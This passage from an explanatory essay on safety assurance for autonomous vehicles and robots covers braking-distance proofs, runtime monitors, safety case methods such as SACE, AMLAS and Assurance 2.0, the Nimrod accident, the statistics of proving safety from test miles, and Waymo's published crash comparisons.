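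In the proof, the front car is assumed to brake harder than the rear one, so the gap between them is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. If the cars are apart at both moments, they are apart throughout. A car that starts with a safe gap, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, will therefore never hit the car in front.

That guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s² and the rear car can brake at 4 m/s², which it may not be able to do on ice. The rear car must also measure the gap and the speeds correctly. If its sensors put the front car's speed at 20 m/s when it is really 18 m/s, a rear car keeping to the calculated minimum will leave 34.1 metres when it needs 38.9. Hasuo cites work on making the rules tolerate such errors, which in practice means keeping a larger gap.

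More cautious assumptions make the car harder to use. If designers assumed the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 59.1 metres, and other drivers would constantly pull into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should help set the assumed values. That seems right, because these values determine how much risk other road users bear.

The RSS rule for limited visibility does not prevent every collision. A car that allowed for a vehicle approaching at any speed from behind every building could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden road users behave reasonably, and in particular that no pedestrian will suddenly step into its path from behind a parked car, although a child might. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that the car will not cause an accident, by their definition of responsibility, not that it will never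 be in one. A similar rule for York's robot would need to assume a maximum speed for people coming round corners, which someone running could exceed.

### Checking the rules by machine

People can make mistakes in proofs, especially for road layouts more complicated than a single lane. In 2022 Hasuo noted that the existing proofs for RSS were on paper and recommended theorem provers, programs that check every step of a proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, for motion along the lane. The translation of the model into Python preserves the safety proof, so the code also avoids collisions as long as real cars move as the model assumes. Engineers still have to establish that the sensors supply correct inputs.

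*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses the RSS rules as obligations and permissions and deliberately leaves out the equations of motion, so engineers can derive what the rules imply for a car's planner without modelling its brakes.

A proof about the rules doesn't show that a given car obeys them. Hasuo says this is hard to show because the driving software is too complex, particularly if it includes machine learning, and because each of a huge number of driving situations needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo's workaround is to leave the complex software unverified and add a simple controller that executes only the responses proven safe. A switching component switches the car to the simple controller when a safety condition is about to fail. In situations that no rule covers, the complex software keeps driving the car and the guarantee doesn't apply.

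### Runtime monitors

The switching component is a kind of runtime monitor, a separate component that watches a running system and intervenes when the system is about to break a safety rule. Monitors are attractive because they are small, and engineers can prove things about a small program that they can't prove about a large one.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a monitor for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot. The monitor reads the robot's lidar and, if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres, sends a stop command that overrides the navigation software. The decision rule is a single plan of a few lines, written in a language intended for verification.

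Benjumea and colleagues verified the rule by model checking, in which a program checks every possible execution for one that breaks a stated property. They proved that whenever the monitor believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. They also modelled the component that passes on speed commands and proved that the modelled component sends only zero speed after it receives a stop request.

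The property they proved is weaker than the original requirement that the robot must stop immediately. Their model checker can't handle explicit time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually". Even at the York robot's low speed of 0.25 metres per second, a robot covers 5 centimetres in a fifth of a second, so a late stop would be no use. The monitor also adds the belief that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the command, without measuring the robot's speed, so the proof would still hold if the motors didn't respond.

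Benjumea and colleagues left the processing of sensor data out of the model checking, so they did not prove that the monitor detects when the robot is too close to an obstacle. Their tests provide some of the missing evidence. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path during its mission, and it stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold distance. In simulation, the monitor intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software, which suggests that the monitor was needed. They also warn that stopping is not always safe, for example if the robot stops near a hazard.

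The monitor and the navigation software use the same lidar and computer. If the lidar fails to detect a glass door, neither will react to it. Benjumea and colleagues call this a compromise for a prototype and would prefer separate sensors and processors. Separate sensors would help only if they failed in different circumstances, since two lidars might both miss the glass.

At York's blind corner, even a perfect distance monitor would act late, because no sensor on the robot can detect somebody who is still behind the wall. A useful monitor would have to limit the robot's speed before anyone came into view, so it would need the locations of corners. The building's management system can get these from the floor plan instead of the robot's sensors. That makes it a more independent check on permanent corners, provided it doesn't rely on the robot's own estimate of its position.

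## How is a safety case for an autonomous system built, and does it work?

A speed limit at blind corners, a proof about a stop command and an independent monitor each address part of the risk. Engineers still have to argue that such measures together make the robot safe enough. For conventional software, standards provide much of this argument. IEC 61508 lists the measures that developers should apply at each integrity level, and a developer who has applied them can claim to comply.

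*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why such tables would be hard to write for machine learning. The standards never state how much each measure reduces software faults, so nobody can pick measures for a neural network that are known to be equally effective. Trained models also get between one in ten and one in a thousand inputs wrong on common classification tasks, while a safety function that acts on demand may fail only between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times at the highest integrity level.

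A table also omits the reasons why its measures, taken together, are enough for safety. This does little harm when safety functions are simple, as the committees that wrote the tables assumed, but swerving around people is not a simple function for a robot. Adler and Klaes therefore proposed that each system's developers argue why the measures they chose are enough. This gives developers more freedom but makes reviewing harder, because there is no longer a fixed list of measures to check.

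### The eight stages of SACE

The analysis of a robot's decisions is one of 31 activities in York's SACE guidance, which Hawkins and colleagues group into eight stages. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a safety case pattern, a template in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the system's details. The last column shows what each stage might involve for the package robot.

| Stage | What engineers do | Package robot |
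|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Describe what the system does by itself, where, and in which scenarios | It carries packages but people load them; some walls are glass |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find decisions that could lead to harm | It keeps its speed while somebody comes round a blind corner |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify how the whole system must behave | It slows to 0.25 metres per second before a blind corner |
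| 4. Safety requirements | Divide that behaviour among the parts | The planner marks corners and the motor controller holds the limit |
| 5. Design | Choose an architecture and justify it | A separate monitor enforces the limit |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers that the design has introduced | The lidar misses a glass wall, so engineers add another type of sensor |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Plan for the system leaving its domain | The lift opens on a floor that nobody has mapped |
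| 8. Verification | Test the system, or prove things about it | Trials at each corner, plus simulation |

Engineers return to earlier stages whenever they learn something new at a later one. They also repeat stages 4, 5, 6 and 8 at each level of the design, first for the whole robot and then for its subsystems. Stage 3 may include a smaller domain for when something has broken. For example, a passenger shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors might carry on at low speed until it reaches a safe place.

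The top claim of the safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues split it into a claim about operation inside the defined context and a claim about operation outside it. Filled in for the package robot, with the labels of the York pattern, part of the argument might look like this:

- G0: The robot is sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life.
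  - G1: It is sufficiently safe inside its operating context, the mapped floors of the building.
    - G3: The engineers have sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario, including the one at the blind corner.
      - G4: The robot's design satisfies the safe operating concept, which includes the limit of 0.25 metres per second.
        - G5: The design implements the speed limit.
          - G8: Speed logs from trials at each corner show that the robot obeys it.
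        - G6: The engineers have dealt with failures that the design could introduce, such as a lidar that misses glass.
  - G7: The robot remains sufficiently safe outside that context.
    - G7.1: It recognises when it is leaving the mapped floors.
    - G7.2: It then follows a strategy that keeps the risk acceptably low.
    - G7.3: It stays safe while it crosses the boundary.

The York pattern requires engineers to argue that their hazard analysis was thorough, rather than assume it found everything. A small black square next to the list of hazardous scenarios marks where this separate argument is needed. The engineers have to show that they analysed every relevant decision and every interaction with the surroundings, and that somebody checked the result, for example through an independent review or a simulation. This doesn't prove that the list is complete, but it gives a reviewer something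 specific to challenge, such as a decision analysis that never considered bags left beside desks.

The branch for operation outside the context deserves as much work as the branch for operation inside it, because a robot can leave its domain without detecting that it has. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow, and has to decide what to do in sleet. Sometimes the system can't measure the boundary directly. A car whose domain has a maximum rainfall might treat the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as the limit, which is safe if the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the real limit. Engineers have to consider what happens if the system detects the boundary too late, detects one that isn't there, or keeps switching between "inside" and "outside".

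Once an autonomous system is outside its intended operating conditions, the safest strategy may be to return to them, as when a submersible that has sunk too deep rises. Handing control to a person is another option, but a slow one. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have needed about 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car, while Uber's operator in Tempe had a fifth of a second before the crash. Whichever strategy is chosen also needs its own hazard analysis, as Cruise's rule about pulling over showed.

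### What SACE leaves out

The top claim covers the robot's whole life, but SACE covers only work done before the robot enters service. It requires engineers to plan for operation and maintenance, but it doesn't cover how to manage safety once the robot is running. Several of Waymo's problems arose during operation, including the wrong answer from a remote assistant and the freeway repair that didn't work. A company could complete all eight stages and still need a separate argument about how it would notice and correct such failures.

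SACE also deals with only one autonomous system at a time. The robot's safety case has to consider other robots that it might meet, but not the extra hazards of several systems working together. York's own delivery service uses several robots, so its full safety case would have to go beyond the guidance.

The third omission is legal and ethical. Hawkins and colleagues describe how hard it is to define "sufficiently safe", but leave the definition to others. The UK Law Commission asked the public to choose between three standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. The people who judge whether a risk is acceptable, such as a car's engineers, are also usually not the ones who bear it, such as its passengers and other road users.

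### Tracing one requirement through a learned component

SACE does not cover individual components. For those that use machine learning, York's engineers supply that part of the argument with a companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson and colleagues divide AMLAS into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. AMLAS covers conventional models such as image classifiers, not large language models.

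Paterson and colleagues use the example of a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable for the car, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and estimate how many signs it will pass. They also work out how far away the car must see a sign to stop comfortably. The camera takes many pictures of each sign as the car approaches, so the detector doesn't have to succeed in every one. The resulting requirement is that the detector must correctly detect and locate any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

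Developers can't train a network on that sentence, so the next stage translates it into a required mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. A second requirement is that the score must hold up in different amounts of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and for signs that are damaged or partly hidden.

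The data have to reflect these conditions. Paterson and colleagues set five data requirements, and meeting them involves some compromises:

- **The images must resemble those from the car's own camera.** The available images came from a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance.
- **All the signs must be British.** The images came from Germany, so somebody has to find and remove the signs that don't apply.
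- **The box drawn round each sign must contain all of it, including any hidden part.** The labelling staff receive training and others check a random sample.
- **Every type of sign must appear equally often.** Some wildlife warnings were too rare, so the developers merged them into one class.
- **Every realistic combination of conditions must appear.** There were too few pictures in heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones.

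The last requirement is demanding because the categories for the six conditions allow 1,728 combinations, although some, such as strong glare in thick fog, may hardly ever occur.

During verification, people who did not develop the model test it on images that the developers have never had. These images should be deliberately difficult. For example, Paterson and colleagues use a tool that adds increasing amounts of artificial fog. In their illustration, the score falls below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5 on the tool's scale. If the car will never drive in fog that thick during normal operation, the engineers can argue that the detector is robust enough.

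A reviewer can now follow the argument from a missed stop sign to a set of foggy pictures and see where to object, which is more useful than an accuracy figure alone. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs and photographs each one 40 times. If the detector misses one sign in all 40 frames and finds the others every time, it succeeds in 95% of the frames, but the car runs a stop sign. The engineers therefore have to apply the 95% figure to each sign separately, not to all of them together. They also have to relate 0.5 on an artificial scale to how far a driver can see in real fog.

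AMLAS explicitly assumes that the engineers have given the component the right requirements. If nobody thought of the sign that a school crossing warden holds up, the car might not stop for it, even if every requirement was traced perfectly to the data. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) find that the evidence AMLAS calls for is complex and expensive to produce, and that engineers have few tools to automate the work. They add that AMLAS doesn't fully deal with models that keep learning in service.

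### UL 4600 and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives

SACE and AMLAS provide the structure of an argument. Two other documents, which Hawkins and colleagues recommend as further reading, mainly help engineers check that they haven't forgotten a topic.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, mainly driverless cars, and was first published in 2020. It requires a safety case that covers each of a long list of topics or explains why the topic is irrelevant. It sets no pass mark, such as a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, but it does require an independent assessment. The company must also keep measuring whether the claims in its safety case hold true in service, a requirement that fills one of the gaps in SACE.

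SCSC-153B (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) lists objectives at three levels but doesn't prescribe any form of safety argument. One objective for the whole platform is that somebody has defined acceptably safe behaviour. At the architecture level, the system has to tolerate inputs unlike those it was trained on. The lowest level covers the software and hardware that perform a single computation, such as planning a route. Users are expected to show that they have met each objective or argue that it needs only light treatment in their case.

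UL 4600 is easier to audit against, because an assessor can go through its list and ask for the matching part of the safety case. SCSC-153B suits a team that is still deciding how to develop its system, and it applies as readily to a medical diagnosis program as to a car. But its wording is looser, and users have to interpret and defend terms such as "appropriate". As of January 2022, the club had tried the objectives on several projects but considered their justification more theoretical than practical and did not yet regard them as "proven through use".

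### Looking for reasons the claim is false

A reviewer can't judge from a list of topics whether the argument about each one is good. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly to help with that judgment. Its main addition is the defeater, a stated reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gives the example of a small drone. The claim is that its battery has enough charge to complete the mission, and the defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate.

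It is easy to think of defeaters for the claim that the package robot slows down before every blind corner. Somebody may have left a bag that creates a new blind corner, the wheels may slip, or the building's system may have lost contact with the robot. The engineers record each defeater in the safety case next to the claim it threatens. They must then answer the defeater with evidence, change the design, or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

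Assurance 2.0 also restricts the steps that an argument can take. As Chen and colleagues describe it, there are five kinds:

- making an abstract claim concrete
- replacing a claim with an equivalent or more useful one
- splitting a claim into parts
- calculating a result
- drawing a claim from a piece of evidence

A side claim explains why a step in the argument is valid. For example, if engineers split the claim "the robot is safe at corners" into claims about permanent and temporary corners, the side claim is that there are no other kinds of corner. In ordinary Goal Structuring Notation, an engineer can draw the same split without saying why it is complete.

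The aim is confidence so well founded that no credible new information would overturn it. This may be realistic for a closed system, but it is a very high standard for cars in a city, because such information has led Waymo to recall its fleet several times.

Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the British self-driving company Wayve, say that Assurance 2.0 offers no standard way to check that engineers have considered all the relevant claims. They propose reviewing each phase of development under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They say that confirmation bias and handling defeaters in practice remain problems.

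One such problem is that a team can write weak defeaters and then dismiss them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls these "confidence-inflating" and recommends that engineers record why they raised each defeater, how serious it would be and, above all, why they dismissed it. A reviewer can then question the dismissal. The paper also warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to look rigorous.

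### What have companies published?

Waymo published its method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The paper divides the stated goal, "absence of unreasonable risk", into layers. For hazards in the car's behaviour, it sets acceptance criteria that depend partly on how severe the outcome could be and what role the car plays in the conflict. Waymo (2025) says the safety case tests whether its everyday safety processes work, and that the company compares its predictions with crash data after deployment.

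Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, has published more of the argument itself. Aurora says the first version of its framework shows the top four levels of claims. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) is organised around claims of this kind, including that the system drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving and withstands problems such as cyberattacks. The company divides the evidence for these claims into product evidence, such as a test result, and process evidence, such as an internal audit showing that engineers ran the test properly.

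Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, published its safety framework in August 2026. The framework adds up the remaining risk from hardware, software and operations (Zoox, 2026). The result is a predicted number of miles per collision, injury or death, which Zoox uses to decide whether to release new software (The Next Web, *Zoox has shown its safety workings*, 2026). This makes the release decision unusually explicit. But the total leaves out any hazard that nobody has identified, so it can understate the risk. Zoox had recalled all its robotaxis three weeks earlier, according to The Next Web.

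Outsiders can learn from these documents what kind of argument each company makes, but they mostly can't check whether it is sound, because that depends on the lower claims and the evidence beneath them. For the package robot, the equivalent would be publishing the claim that every hazardous scenario is under control without the list of scenarios or the speed logs. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) similarly says that the framework reflects the company's own method and assumptions, and that publishing it doesn't prove the vehicle is safe.

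Companies have started to hire auditors who can see more. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing firm TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing how Waymo manages its safety case and its remote assistance. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and visited the remote operation for several days. They confirmed that both programmes followed industry guidance. About two months later, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. The audit examined whether Waymo had sound procedures and followed them, so one mistake doesn't show that the audit was wrong. But Waymo's announcement gave no figure for how often the assistants make mistakes, which an outsider would need to judge the risk.

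Edge Case, a safety consultancy, audited Aurora's safety case in more depth. It reported in June 2026 that it had reviewed the structure of the whole case over three months and examined a sample of the claims, which it chose itself. It found the case well structured and backed by evidence. Aurora commissioned the audit, and its chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he has no influence on its reports. The conclusion is public, but the claims Edge Case sampled and the faults it found are not.

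### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, published the best-known criticism of safety cases in 2011. She objected that engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think it is, because people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe and overlook evidence against it. She would rather have them assume the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause harm. She also complained that supporters had offered little evidence that safety cases worked.

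Supporters can answer that a good safety case includes the search Leveson wanted. In SACE, engineers look for hazardous scenarios at stage 2 and for failures of their own design at stage 6, before they have a finished argument to defend. Defeaters are a more direct response, and Gohar and Lutz present them as a remedy for confirmation bias. Both answers are only partly convincing, because the people who search for hazards and write defeaters often work for the company that wants to launch the product, and *Defeater Cards* warns that they can treat the work as a formality. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence probably does more to counter the bias than any notation.

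The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the safety case in an official review published in 2009.

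The review found that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The safety case should have revealed this danger, but the people who compiled the case left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when they presented the work as finished. The ministry's team and its independent adviser missed this. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

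This strongly supports Leveson's view of how safety cases go wrong. A bad one may be worse than none, because it leads managers to believe that somebody has dealt with the hazards. Haddon-Cave nevertheless concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That is plausible, since the hazard was there to be found, but nobody can test it. He recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. He wanted them shorter, easier to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" to avoid suggesting that the answer was known in advance.

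The Nimrod's 30 years of flying are also a warning to robotaxi companies, because a long record without a serious accident can make people less curious about hazards that have not yet caused one.

### Is there evidence that safety cases work?

There is very little evidence on whether safety cases work, and most of it is opinion. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports the views of people who use them. These users found safety cases helpful for explaining safety arguments to colleagues from other disciplines and for keeping track of safety issues. Their main complaints were a lack of tools, poor integration with the rest of the development process and a shortage of experienced staff. Users are well placed to judge whether a safety case helps them communicate, but much less able to say whether it has prevented an accident, because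 they never see what would have happened without it.

Accident statistics can't easily show whether safety cases work, either. Lord Cullen recommended many other changes alongside offshore safety cases, so if platforms became safer after Piper Alpha, any of those changes might be the reason. Robotaxi incidents are also hard to interpret. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes although the company had an audited safety case programme, so such a programme doesn't catch every defect. Only Waymo could know how many others it caught before release.

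Experiments would be more informative, and safety researchers do run them. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) set out to compare STPA quantitatively with two older hazard analysis techniques. A similar test of safety cases could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a robot with known faults, give one group a structured argument as well, and count how many faults each group found. This would test the main claim made for safety cases, that they help reviewers see weak steps, though it would not show that they reduce accidents. Without such results, support for safety cases rests on experience and on the sensible idea that people can criticise an argument more easily once it is written down.

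### Can language models find the holes?

Trials of language models provide more numbers, though on a narrower question. In 2024, Gohar and Lutz asked GPT-3.5 to find defeaters in two safety arguments. The first, for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from its own beams, had 61 claims and 103 defeaters written by human analysts. The second, the drone battery argument, had 6 claims and 20 defeaters. They gave the model one claim at a time, with no examples and no other information about the system. Two of the researchers independently compared its answers with the human ones.

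In each argument, the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123 (14%). Many of the missed defeaters challenged an unstated assumption behind a claim. For example, one claim at CERN concerned the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. A human analyst had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not generate this defeater. This weakness is important because unstated assumptions also caused trouble at Warsaw and Tempe.

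When the researchers asked the model for more defeaters for the drone, it produced five reasonable ones that they had missed. One was that the drone might use extra power to dodge an obstacle, such as an attacking bird (birds do attack drones). The model also produced repetitive and far-fetched suggestions, including some about budgets. Gohar and Lutz didn't report how many suggestions an analyst would have to read to find a useful one.

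The trial was small, and a member of the team had written the human defeaters for the drone. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so current models would probably do better. But the researchers measured only whether the model produced the same objections as people did, so even a perfect score would not show that those objections led anyone to a real fault in the accelerator or the drone.

Later work addresses other tasks. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes systems that use GPT-4 models to draft safety cases from patterns. It says that earlier researchers had not tried to automate the review of a finished case, and sets out to do so. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) handles the large number of suggested defeaters by grading them automatically. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) is more cautious, describing the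 methods available at the time as promising but limited in coverage and still reliant on human judgement.

Finding flaws in a safety case seems a better use of these models than drafting one. A reviewer can dismiss a useless objection in a few minutes, but a fluent argument with no substance could produce another safety case like the Nimrod's, for much less money. If a company uses the same model for both jobs, the model may also miss the same problems in review that it missed in drafting.

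## Can test miles and operating records prove safety?

Robotaxis, like the Nimrod, have an operating record that people may take as evidence of safety. A short calculation shows how much confidence such a record can justify.

Suppose that a fleet has the same small probability $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. Its chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is

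$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

The longer the run, the less likely it is that a dangerous fleet managed it by luck. If we want that chance to be no more than $a$, then $e^{-pn}$ must be at most $a$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/a)}{p}$$

A fleet that drives about $\ln(1/a)/p$ miles without a death has shown, with confidence $1-a$, that its death rate is below $p$ per mile. For 95% confidence, $a$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/a)$ is about 3, so the fleet has to drive about three times the distance in which a fleet with death rate $p$ would average one death.

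Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for RAND, an American research organisation. Using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles. The answer has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which requires 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million. But the first-quarter rate can be lower than the annual rate (in 2014 it was also 0.99, against 1.08 for the whole year), so the annual figure is the better benchmark.

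A death during the test doesn't end it, but it does lengthen it. With $k$ deaths, the fleet must drive until a fleet with rate $p$ would have only a 5% chance of having $k$ or fewer. Proving an improvement over human drivers takes much longer:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, after no deaths | 275 million |
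| The same, after one death | 435 million |
| The same, after two deaths | 578 million |
| A lower rate than human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (50% chance of success) | 5 billion |
| The same, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion |
| A lower rate than human drivers, if it is really 5% lower (80% chance of success) | 215 billion |

The figures in the last three rows are so large because the test has to distinguish two similar death rates, such as 0.87 and 1.09, and chance can hide the difference until there have been dozens of deaths. In the 11-billion-mile test, a fleet that was 20% safer would still be in crashes that killed about 99 people.

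Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" through testing before release. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles in the first row. When they wrote, Google had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo drove 50.7 million driverless miles between April and June 2026 alone, and at that rate would cover 275 million in about 16 months. But Waymo drove those miles in public service, so passengers and other road users took the risk before the evidence was available.

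### The limits found in 1993

Safety researchers faced the same problem long before robotaxis. A common target for aircraft is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would require running one computer without failure for about 340,000 years, or a thousand copies for 340 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software at this level.

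They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure probabilities to get a tiny one for the whole system. But versions may fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they almost never do would take about as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

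Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If someone starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for $t$ hours without failing, they should put the probability that it will run for another $s$ hours without failing at $t/(t+s)$, which gives it only an even chance of lasting as long again. Being confident about the next billion hours requires either an enormous amount of experience or very strong reasons for confidence beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual reasons, such as a careful development process or mathematical proof, and did not think these could justify a claim this strong.

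The standard set by human drivers is much less demanding. At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 270 per billion hours. A robotaxi company can therefore hope to show from operating records that it meets this standard, while the maker of a flight computer can't do the same for its own target.

### Adding evidence from before the miles

The formula leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it drives. A safety case, a proof or a good record in simulation should also count as evidence, and Bayesian statistics can combine it with the miles driven. The usual method requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible crash rate, which nobody can honestly supply. An optimistic choice of prior could also produce almost any answer.

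Researchers in London, including Littlewood and Strigini, developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only a limited belief, for example that the death rate has probability $\theta$ of being no higher than some very low rate $\epsilon$. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

The worst case is easy to find when there have been no deaths. It puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$, the worst rate that still counts as very good. The rest goes just above $p$, where the fleet fails to meet the target but is still as likely as possible to have a clean record. After $n$ miles without a death, the probability that the rate is below $p$ is then at least

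$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

In this example, $p$ is RAND's rate of 1.09 and $\epsilon$ is a tenth of it. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the car's rate was no higher than $\epsilon$ would need only 76 million failure-free miles to become 95% sure that the car beats the human rate. One who was 50% sure would need 300 million, and one who was 10% sure would need 524 million.

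A company can therefore avoid years of driving if its prior evidence is good, but not if it is weak. The 50% assessor needs more miles than RAND's formula requires, partly because "95% sure" here describes a belief about this fleet, whereas in RAND's calculation it describes how rarely the test would pass a bad fleet. The method doesn't establish whether 90% is justified, and engineers can't measure that number by driving, so the argument about it returns to the safety case. An assessor would have to explain, for instance, why a company whose freeway repair had just failed deserved 90%.

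### What do the robotaxi records show?

Waymo has the largest record. Its published comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The counts below are inferred from the percentages Waymo reports. The ranges are exact 95% intervals that account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

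| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, so the accuracy of the human benchmark matters more. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in the last row would be about 74%. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference.

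The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169. Waymo also had fewer head-on airbag crashes, and fewer that followed another collision, than the benchmark, but the differences were not statistically significant.

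The company did all of this analysis itself. Its staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in 2025 with 56.7 million miles of data, and anyone can download the figures. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found similar reductions in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports these reductions as 88% for property damage claims and 92% for bodily injury claims. They were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, which is a harder test.

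The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reviews the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), this was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. The reduction is 68%, or roughly 60% to 76% after allowing for chance in the 64 crashes. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

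The results for individual cities are less consistent. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and years, and Waymo's weighting raises the benchmark if its cars spend more time in dangerous districts, so they don't contradict each other. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag reports that this figure is based on about 555,000 miles. An average human driver would have had roughly two crashes in that distance, so one crash more or fewer would change the result substantially.

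IIHS did its analysis independently of Waymo, but Waymo wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage. No law requires Waymo to publish its mileage, and other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

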